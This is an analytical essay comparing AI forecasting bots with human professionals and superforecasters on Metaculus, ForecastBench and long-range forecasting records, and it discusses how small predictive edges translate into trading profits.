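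The bot team consisted of the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team by being lucky on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The bot team's score was then

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 66%, the bots scored −9.5. An average of zero means that the teams did equally well.

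In Blume and Easley's market, the same ratio of probabilities determines who gets rich. A team with an average lead of 20 points would double its wealth relative to the other team every three or four questions, while a team with a lead of 0.26 points would need about 270 questions to do so.

### From a clear human lead to a tie

The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. The last interval is an estimate based on the p-value that Metaculus published.

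| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The gap seemed to widen in early 2025, though the intervals overlap too much to be sure. Metaculus suggests that new question types were partly responsible. The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots did especially badly on the multiple-choice questions added later. The professionals were also learning to work as a team. The bots were still improving. One that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in all four contests fell from 4th place to 82nd as others overtook it, although the field had also grown.

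In spring 2026 the professionals had the better forecast on 64% of the shared questions, but Metaculus found that the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the averages were close. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie for summer. In Metaculus's individual rankings for that season, people still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

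The bots' results also depended on combining them into teams. In spring, the best single bot trailed the professional team by 4.5 points. Adding more bots to a team helped only if the added bots were good. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest trailed by 12 points.

AI caught up with professional forecasters roughly when projected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that standard models would pass the professionals by mid-2027. A later review by Metaculus (2026) estimated that well-built forecasting bots are about nine months ahead of the standard models they use, which implies that the best bots would match the professionals in the second half of 2026.

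### Edges too small for the contest to detect

Scores in the spring contest varied by about 18 points from question to question. Over 99 questions, that gives a standard error of about 1.8 points in the average score, so a lead had to be about 3.6 points to be distinguishable from luck. That is roughly the lead a forecaster would expect from knowing that an event has a 63% chance when a rival says 50%.

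Much smaller edges can make a trader rich. A bettor who wins 55% of even-odds bets would score only half a point more per question than a rival who always forecasts 50%. If scores kept varying as much as they did in spring, FutureEval would need about 5,300 shared questions to detect that lead. At three contests a year, collecting them would take about 18 years.

The tie therefore rules out a large AI lead on these questions, but it is equally compatible with no edge on either side, a small edge for the professionals, or an edge big enough for the bots to take over Blume and Easley's market.

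### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs a cup that people and AI systems can both enter, with about fifty questions over four months. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and an AI built by the startup Preseen came third. During the summer cup, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning. AI systems went on to take first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

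Jeffrey Liang built the winning forecaster in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. It beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. If one person can build a winning forecaster with so little time and money, a company with a better one may not keep its lead for long.

With fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Few of the top ten people and bots in spring were still in the top ten when Alexander checked partway through the summer. The cup's human entrants may also not be the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

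The cup rewards forecasters who get close to the right answer early and stay there, so it helps to check the news constantly. Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the pope's travel plans. This advantage comes from doing more work rather than from drawing better conclusions from the same information.

Contests that give everyone the same questions also don't measure how many questions a forecaster can answer, which may be where AI has its biggest advantage. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, so an AI that is no more skilled could answer far more questions for the same money.

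### ForecastBench and its 2024 baseline

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Freeciv tests, also runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. A program writes half of them from data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these, forecasters see the site's probability, usually called the market price, from ten days before their answers are due.

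The human baseline is much older than the AI forecasts. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, a detailed pseudonymous analysis, that 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions on a single day in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, and a system that got easier ones would have a better Brier score without being more skilled. The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from its score. For a market question, that estimate is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

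In October 2025 superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and the best AI model had 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

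A modest difference could still exist despite the "indistinguishable" result, because the p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41 and the data were too noisy to show one. The Institute says the results fit parity better than an AI lead, and that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, published a reply, *Not So Fast*, within weeks. The reply objects that the Institute compared AI systems that keep improving with people who had stopped forecasting two years earlier. Those people had also worked largely alone, with little chance to revise their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and update often.

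FutureEval avoids most of these problems because its professionals answered current questions and could talk to each other. They only tied with the AI systems. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's statement that professionals had won every contest by a large margin. That was true up to mid-2025, but by spring 2026 the margin was 1.25 points.

Its complaint about the questions is harder to answer. The Institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past data helps a lot with both. A government trying to predict how a neighbor will respond to a new kind of sanction has no such data, and AI may be much weaker at questions like that.

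Good Judgment also raises the possibility that models copy the crowd's forecasts, which could bring their scores close to a superforecaster's. In an earlier analysis, the Institute found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model was shown.

### Beating people and beating the price

In August 2026, Dominus compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, with the market price. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them. With 527 tests, some forecasters would seem to beat the market by luck, and after a correction for this, none demonstrably beat it.

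As of August 2026, scores on the market questions show how much of a forecaster's apparent skill can come from the market price. Higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| The Institute's standard AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price they were shown, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
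| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the standard models did hardly better than a coin toss. They did far better when shown the price, but would have done better still by copying it.

Only the superforecasters and Cassi's system came close to passing the test. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, and Cassi's was 0.022 better. Dominus argues that both should be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis, and both pass that test. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, though their result rests on only 57 questions. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, because the Institute had singled it out for leading the same leaderboard, and the leader among hundreds of entries has usually been lucky.

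The test was also somewhat harder than it sounds, because it compared forecasters with the price on the day their answers were due. That price was ten days newer than the one they had been shown and a little more accurate, so some forecasters may have improved on the price they saw and still failed to beat the newer one.

An AI can forecast better than human experts and still lose money trading against the market. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. An expert estimates 70%, an AI estimates 64%, and a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens sells for 61 cents. The AI's estimate is much more accurate than the expert's, but if the AI buys the contract based on that estimate, it will lose one cent on average.

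A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market price and still make money. Suppose the same contract has a true probability of 60% and a price of 65 cents, and the AI's forecast is 53%. The AI is off by 7 points and the market by only 5. A Kelly bettor who fully trusted the AI would bet too much and lose money in the long run. A bettor who averaged the AI's forecast with the price would get 59%, bet less and profit. An AI therefore needs information that the price doesn't already reflect, and Dominus's test doesn't directly measure whether it has any. Some forecasting firms do report large trading profits.

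Good Judgment describes a smaller comparison by the Financial Times, covering the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI forecaster matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its chance at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%.

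One correct call like this is weak evidence. Even if the true chance had been 92%, someone who said 100% would have looked better than the market 92% of the time. The Federal Reserve makes only about eight scheduled decisions a year, so it would take many years to learn whether the superforecasters' confidence was justified.

Many decisions in politics and technology have no market price. A party choosing where to send volunteers only has to judge the races better than the other party's analysts, and a battery manufacturer only has to make better choices than its competitors. For them, a contest between AI and people is the more relevant test. But rivals can use AI too. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized forecasters. A party with the best forecasting system would therefore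 lead a rival using a standard model by about six months.

### How much room is left

If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit set by irreducible uncertainty, AI will stop improving soon after it passes them. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans using simple automated tools. They think that AI can far outperform people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal there, and that few real-world tasks are like that.

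A forecaster's record can't show how accurate forecasts could become. Suppose half the events in a set have a 90% chance of happening and half have a 10% chance, but nobody has learned to tell the two groups apart. A forecaster who says 50% every time will match the overall frequency and get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. All of that error will look irreducible until someone finds a way to tell the groups apart and scores 0.09.

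Arguments about the limit therefore depend on comparisons with past improvements. Daniel Reeves, who coauthored a 2010 study of prediction markets, argues that little room for improvement is left. In the study, markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% at predicting sports results and 6% for films' box office takings. If all the traders in a market can barely improve on a simple formula, the formula may already be near the limit.

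Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that these percentages make the improvement look smaller than it was. In sports, the simple model used each team's record and which team was playing at home. It beat a model that used only the home team by 0.8 percentage points. The market gained another 0.4 points, half as much as the gain from knowing how good the teams were. Sports leagues also try to keep games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. The film model already used the number of screens that would show each film and how often people searched for it online, which account for most of the difference between a small independent film and a blockbuster.

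He adds that world events have proved more predictable than sports. Markets in the sports study improved on a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13. Part of that 0.13 takes no skill, because about 70% of Metaculus questions resolve to "no" and someone who answered 30% to everything would already gain 0.04. The comparison also measures only what people have achieved so far, and doesn't show whether most of the remaining error of about 0.12 could be eliminated.

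Alexander estimates the ceiling on a scale where an average person scores about 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI eventually beats the best people by as much as markets beat simple models in Reeves's study, it will reach 56. If AI beats Samotsvety, the best team of superforecasters, by as much as Samotsvety says it beat earlier superforecasters, AI will reach 65. He also considers the progress of chess programs since they overtook people. He bases his 70% estimate for large further gains on comparisons like these.

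These estimates are more useful as illustrations than as evidence. They assume that another improvement about as large as an earlier one is possible, which Reeves doubts. Alexander acknowledges that several points on the scale are rough guesses, and Samotsvety may overstate its own record.

He argues more persuasively that the limit on forecasting accuracy probably differs between questions. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to predict whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, whereas a match between two equal teams would stay close to a coin toss. An average over many kinds of question could hide a large edge on a few, which might be the ones worth betting on.

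The bots' mistakes are more direct evidence that they can still improve. They fail to open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes make errors with probability. One bot lost 80 points on one question because it mixed up units. In early 2025, a simple statistical correction for overconfidence and similar errors improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, according to Metaculus. If bots with faults like these can tie with the best people, fixing the faults should put them at least slightly ahead.

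The 2026 results don't yet settle whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right. They would expect a lasting tie, but a temporary tie would also occur if AI were in the process of overtaking people. If the bots had kept gaining on the professionals as fast as they did between mid-2025 and early 2026, they would have been about 7 points ahead by summer. They were level instead, which may be an early sign of a plateau. But the margin of error was about 6 points either way, and the earlier gains were largest on the newer question types, where the bots had started furthest behind.

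The prediction could also be right without refuting the small-edge claim, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would count as meaningful. An AI that led the best human teams by one point per question would hardly count as superhuman, but it would have twice the lead of the 55% bettor. However, these contests don't show that AI has such a lead, and most of their questions resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about accuracy years ahead.

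Future contests with professionals may not show how much can be predicted either, because people use AI tools too. In an experiment with 991 participants that Metaculus cites, an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasts by 24–28%. If professionals get better whenever AI does, the gap could stay near zero for years while both sides become much more accurate. Researchers therefore also need a comparison that doesn't improve over time. ForecastBench's superforecaster forecasts from 2024 are useful for this because they are fixed. The Institute would still need another way to measure the difficulty of market questions, since traders also use AI and market prices are becoming more accurate as it improves.

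## The record of long-range forecasts

The 2026 contests tested forecasts over months, which is far enough ahead for an AI that trades or keeps adjusting its plans. But to back the right technology early or draft a law that will last, an AI must forecast years or decades ahead. There are few records of forecasts that far ahead, and people made almost all of those forecasts.

### Political experts at five years

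From 1987 to 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts from political experts, mostly for events one, three or five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. On changes of leader, policy and economic conditions, they also had trouble beating a rule that assumed past frequencies would continue. Kokotajlo (2019) notes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that extending the recent trend in each case beat all the experts.

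Kokotajlo also writes that many of the experts did worse than chance. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) rejects the popular version of this claim, that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts. But in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance by five years out. He saw no evidence that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

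### How far ahead superforecasters see

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA held from 2011 to 2015. Sotala's comparison of superforecasters predicting 300 days ahead with other participants predicting 100 days ahead comes from this tournament. Tetlock and Gardner's book gives the 100-day figure, across all four years, though some retellings give 60. Tetlock later compared superforecasters at 400 days with other participants at about 80, using a measure of how well forecasters separate events that happen from events that don't.

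Good Judgment's *Superforecasters* (2021) reports an even wider gap. People forecasting on the company's public website had larger errors 30 days before a result than its superforecasters had at any point up to 300 days before. The tournament made a different comparison, and the company was assessing its own forecasters.

The tournament result can be read as showing that superforecasters see three times as far as others, or that they see 200 days further. Both descriptions fit the data within a year, but they imply very different leads at longer range. When others can see ten years ahead, superforecasters can see 30 years ahead if their lead is a multiple, but only about ten and a half if it is a fixed number of days. The mathematics of chaos supports the fixed number, at least for systems like the weather. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so its results can't show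 which description is right.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few forecasters some much longer-range questions, without expecting much from them. The 25-year outcomes were known by 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare nuclear weapons and test one within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

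Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives a forecaster a fair chance. They avoided questions that were impossible to answer, such as who would be US president in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build nuclear weapons.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. Specialists are people who had worked on the subject professionally, and generalists are the other forecasters. The "true frequency" rule forecasts the same probability for every case, equal to the rate of change that actually occurred. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so the rule is harder to beat than it looks.

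| Subject and range | Always say "no change" | True frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

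On nuclear weapons, specialists had half the error of the true-frequency rule at 25 years. Their lead over generalists grew with the forecast horizon, from about 0.01 at five years to 0.03 at 10 and 25. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that got the bomb than to one that did not. For specialists, this fell from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while for generalists it fell from 93% to 89%. A small edge could therefore become more visible at long range, as the horizon formula implies.

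On borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but specialists had no lead at any distance. Both groups also got much worse with time.

### Why some distant things are predictable

A question isn't hard to forecast just because it concerns the distant future. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, points out that we can easily predict what most people will do tomorrow, and can also plausibly predict that the continents will one day rejoin. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, who also commented on the study, thinks difficulty depends mainly on how regular the causes are. Everyone gets the answer right when the causes are very regular and nobody does when they are very irregular, so expertise helps in the cases between.

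Building a nuclear bomb has known requirements, including the technology and a government that wants one. Borders change for too many different reasons to list in the same way. A specialist in 1997 might have known a great deal about Quebec but nothing useful about Eritrea.

The specialists were better than the generalists at predicting which countries would build nuclear weapons and which would not. In 25-year forecasts, they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71–75% chance of building them, compared with the generalists' 51–54%. They also gave lower chances to most of the countries that never built a bomb, such as Iraq (37% against 49%) and Taiwan (1% against 7%). The commentator Etel Solingen suggests that generalists relied on one theory, that threatened states arm themselves if they can, and paid too little attention to domestic politics and sanctions.

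If that is right, the edge may be easy to copy. Tetlock and colleagues propose testing whether a short checklist could turn generalists into "instant experts" between 2024 and 2049.

Some errors in long-range forecasts also come from faulty arithmetic rather than a lack of knowledge. If an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years mostly raised their later figures by less than this arithmetic requires. An AI could correct this with very little computation, but raising the forecasts would not always have helped, because the 25-year forecasts on nuclear weapons were already about 6 percentage points too high on average.

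Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy most for predictions 25 years ahead, where random error was largest. This favors those who can collect many independent opinions over those who can only run many copies of one AI model.

### What so small a sample allows

Only three countries on the list acquired nuclear weapons. They account for all five of the 42 questions where the answer was yes, because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years. Only four of the 1988 forecasters were nuclear specialists.

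The statistical test puts the chance that the specialists' lead was luck at less than one in a thousand. But it treats each question at each forecast distance as one of 126 separate cases. Six of those are about North Korea, so a forecaster who was right about North Korea for one good reason gets credit six times. The lead is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the test suggests.

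The working conditions could also have hidden some skill. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero.

The forecasts could also be scored against only one course of history. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. Had one broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues did test smaller changes to history. Counting Iran as a nuclear power barely changed the specialists' lead, and adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

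There is some evidence that people can forecast a few slow-moving things 25 years ahead, and that some people do it better than others. At 25 years, specialists outscored generalists by an average of 0.09 per question on a logarithmic score. In Blume and Easley's market, that would increase a specialist's wealth by about 9% relative to a generalist's for each bet. A trader who makes one even-odds bet a day and wins 55% of them gains as much in 18 days, but the specialist has to wait 25 years unless the price moves the right way earlier and someone will buy the bet.

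The forecasts might be worth far more to a government or a patient institution, but only if it knows how to act on them. The study did not cover what would make a bomb more or less likely. Poast objects that policymakers need to know this, for instance whether easing sanctions on Iran would raise or lower the risk. Readers still admire John Maynard Keynes for warning in 1919 that the peace treaty with Germany would have terrible consequences, but Tetlock and colleagues note that many people who shared his view may later have favored appeasing Hitler.

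### Technology trends

Forecasts about technology are hard to score. Luke Muehlhauser's 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, cites, for example, a 1975 forecast that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000. It is unclear whether 800 megabits a second would count. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if the necessary data are secret or, as Open Philanthropy points out, no longer collected. Muehlhauser also found that forecasters' incentives to be accurate were usually weak or unclear, so a bad record may partly reflect a lack of effort.

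Some old forecasts of clearly defined quantities look accurate. One forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion.

The costs of many technologies also follow trends. In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies by forecasting from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random yearly shocks, and their formula for how errors should grow as forecasts look further ahead matched the actual errors well.

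A simple version shows what an edge could add. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation *σ*, and a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data. The variance of the forecast error *t* years ahead is

*σ*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which nobody can foresee. The second comes from misjudging the trend. It grows with the square of how far ahead the forecast looks, so it eventually outweighs the first.

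With shocks of 10% a year and 20 years of data, knowing the exact trend would cut the typical error by only 2% for a forecast one year ahead, but by 11% at five years and 29% at 20. An AI that is slightly better at judging how fast a technology will improve therefore gains most on distant questions. However, it gets little feedback on them, and a rival with the same data can estimate nearly the same trend. The formula also assumes that the trend never changes, an assumption that failed for AI.

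### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its near-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

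Later forecasts had the same fault. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of them, including his own. He had been more optimistic than most people about the two tests at the top of the table.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
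| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem of Millennium Prize standing | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

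Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought wildly aggressive, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

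Forecasts have also failed at short range. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months. The same forecasters were predicting elections and central bank decisions very well at the time.

### Why the best forecasters missed it

One defense is that good forecasters should see their 5% events happen one time in 20. The AI questions are also so closely related that missing them all might count as one miss. Five independent events with a 5% chance each would all happen about three times in ten million, but the chance could be as high as 5% if they all depend on whether AI progress speeds up.

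That excuse was fair for the 2022 forecasts but is weaker for the 2025 ones, because forecasters had by then seen three years of surprises and could have adjusted.

Todd attributes some of his own errors to uncertainty about whether the 2024 speed-up in AI progress would last. In early 2025 he couldn't tell, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He says he also misread low scores. On a test where progress follows a logarithmic curve, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a very low score may be close to reaching a high one.

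Superforecasters usually begin with how often similar things have happened and then adjust a little. This works well in politics, where most dramatic predictions fail. Some of the experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted suspect that it works badly on AI, where people who started from one big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, did better. Expecting trends to continue can also lead to mistakes. In the tests by Merrill and colleagues, the more capable models extended fast growth too readily and made huge errors when hyperinflation stopped. Neither habit is enough without knowing which trends will continue, and no contest has yet shown that anyone can reliably tell.

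This also makes it hard to say who deserves credit for accurate forecasts. Company leaders forecast well, but they had reasons to promise rapid progress whatever they believed. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilled for as long as it lasts, like the unskilled traders in Massari's urn example whose fixed belief happened to be right.

The miss matters for the small-edge claim because contests weigh every question equally. A forecaster can lead on 99 ordinary questions, be badly wrong about which industry is about to transform the economy, and still win the contest. An investor or a government with the same record could lose out to a mediocre forecaster who got that one question right. An AI that learns its method from superforecasters might inherit this weakness. Telling the AI to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem because, according to the Institute's experts,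 it then just raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what would follow.

Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting what it will change. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that radiology would no longer be a profession within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), a commentary from a conservative outlet, quotes him explaining that he was wrong because cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and because he had modeled the whole profession on one former student who only read scans and never talked to people. Todd, who expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, was right that most of the economy would carry on much as normal. An AI that foresaw a technical breakthrough perfectly could still misjudge who would profit from it.

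### Testing AI on a future it has never seen

No AI forecaster has existed for ten years, so none has a ten-year record. The closest evidence comes from the Freeciv tests, in which the typical model did worse than a coin toss when forecasting 150 turns ahead. However, a game with fixed rules is a poor substitute for 25 years of politics.

Researchers can't test the foresight of today's models with the questions from 1997, because the models have already learned about events such as India's nuclear tests, and telling them to forget those events doesn't work reliably. In the ideal experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, researchers would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and then ask it to forecast them. If the AI knew nothing after 1997, they could immediately score its forecasts for the next 25 years and compare them with those of Tetlock's 34 forecasters, who answered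 the same questions that year.

The knowledge would be hard to remove completely. A model may no longer be able to state that Pakistan tested a nuclear bomb in 1998 but still give Pakistan a suspiciously high probability of testing one. Training a new model only on old texts is cleaner, but a single later preface in a scanned book could reveal an answer. There is also less old text to learn from, so a poor result might mean only that the model was weak.

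Such an AI could answer thousands of questions about 1997–2022 instead of 61, which would reduce the noise a lot. But all the questions would cover the same 25 years, and one large shock could affect many of the outcomes. Researchers could repeat the test with models whose training data ends in 1925, 1950 and 1975. They would have to settle on their methods before looking at the scores, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model until it "predicts" the fall of the Soviet Union is using knowledge that no forecaster had at the time.

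## Trading results and what limits them

Traders often learn within days whether their bets have paid off, while an AI's forecasts about 2050 may take decades to score. Markets are therefore where people have most often turned a small forecasting edge into money, and the best trading firms have long track records. A few have earned billions of dollars, but none has come close to the fortunes Kelly's formula would predict if growth never slowed.

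### The Medallion fund

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded the investment firm Renaissance Technologies in 1982. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) describes how the finance professor Bradford Cornell tried to explain the results of its main fund, Medallion. Cornell took his figures from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Simons. From 1988 to 2018, the fund averaged 66% a year before fees and never had a losing year. After fees the average was about 39%, because Renaissance eventually charged 5% of assets each year plus 44% of profits.

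Renaissance declined to comment, and the after-fee returns vary between sources. For 2016, Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) gives 25%, while Cornell's table gives about 36%.

The best-known figure for Medallion's accuracy is hearsay. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. A Kelly bettor with that success rate at even odds would need about 4,500 independent bets to grow their capital by 66% in a year. Medallion probably made far more trades than that. If the figure is right, many of those trades must have been parts of the same decision, or trading costs must have taken much of the gain.

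Cornell compared Medallion with an imaginary investor who knew at the start of every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two. This investor would have turned $100 in 1988 into $331,288 by the end of 2018 by making 372 perfect decisions. At Medallion's rate of return before fees, which came from a huge number of slightly favorable decisions, the same $100 would have become about $399 million, or 1,200 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of making many trades, because Medallion also borrowed heavily, and Zuckerman thinks people overlook how much cheap borrowing helped.

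Luck is a poor explanation for the record, because an average gain of 66% would be surprising from a fund with no skill. The 31 years without a loss are weaker evidence. A fund with no skill and a 75% chance of making money each year would go that long without a loss about once in 7,500 tries, so one such streak among thousands of funds wouldn't be surprising.

Nobody could have turned $100 into $399 million, because Renaissance didn't let the money compound. It closed Medallion to outside investors in 1993 and has paid out profits to keep the fund from growing. Between 2010 and 2018 the fund earned more than 29% after fees every year, yet its size stayed at about $10 billion. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* puts Medallion's total trading profits since 1988 at $100 billion. At Cornell's growth rate, a single investment of $25,000 would have grown to that sum.

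Renaissance also runs two larger funds for outsiders, with different strategies and ordinary results. In 2018 they gained 8.5% and 3.2%, while Medallion gained 76% before fees. One of the two larger funds, Renaissance Institutional Equities, lost about 4% in the first half of 2026 and then gained 9.2% in July, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026). If Renaissance could apply Medallion's edge to any amount of money, it would have little reason to run the other funds so differently.

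### Why large trades use up their own profit

Someone who buys a large number of shares pushes the price up before the order is complete. Across many markets, researchers have found that this price impact roughly follows a square-root law:

price impact = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q*/*V*)

Here *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the normal daily trading volume, *σ* is the daily volatility (how much the price typically moves in a day), and *Y* is a constant close to 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. In 2024 Yuki Sato and Kiyoshi Kanazawa tested the law on eight years of orders from the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found that it held very closely for individual shares.

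Suppose a share moves by 2% on a typical day and an AI's forecasts are worth an average of 0.5% per trade. If *Y* is 1 and the AI pays the full impact on its whole order, then

profit = *Q* × (0.5% − 2% × √(*Q*/*V*))

Profit peaks when the order is about 2.8% of daily volume, where price impact cancels two thirds of the edge. At 6.25%, it cancels the whole edge, and a larger order loses money even though the forecast was good. In a share with $1 billion of daily trading, the best order is about $28 million and earns an average of $46,000.

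If the edge doubles to 1%, the best order is four times as large and the profit is eight times as large, because the AI also earns twice as much on each dollar. By the same arithmetic, halving the edge cuts the profit to an eighth. The table applies this calculation to share markets that together trade $1 trillion a day, roughly the worldwide total. It assumes that the AI has a new, independent forecast for every share on each of 252 trading days, and that price changes follow a bell curve.

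| Trades that win | Average edge | Best order, as share of daily volume | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.05% | 0.03% | $12 million |
| 55% | 0.25% | 0.7% | $1.5 billion |
| 60% | 0.5% | 2.8% | $12 billion |
| 69% | 1% | 11% | $93 billion |

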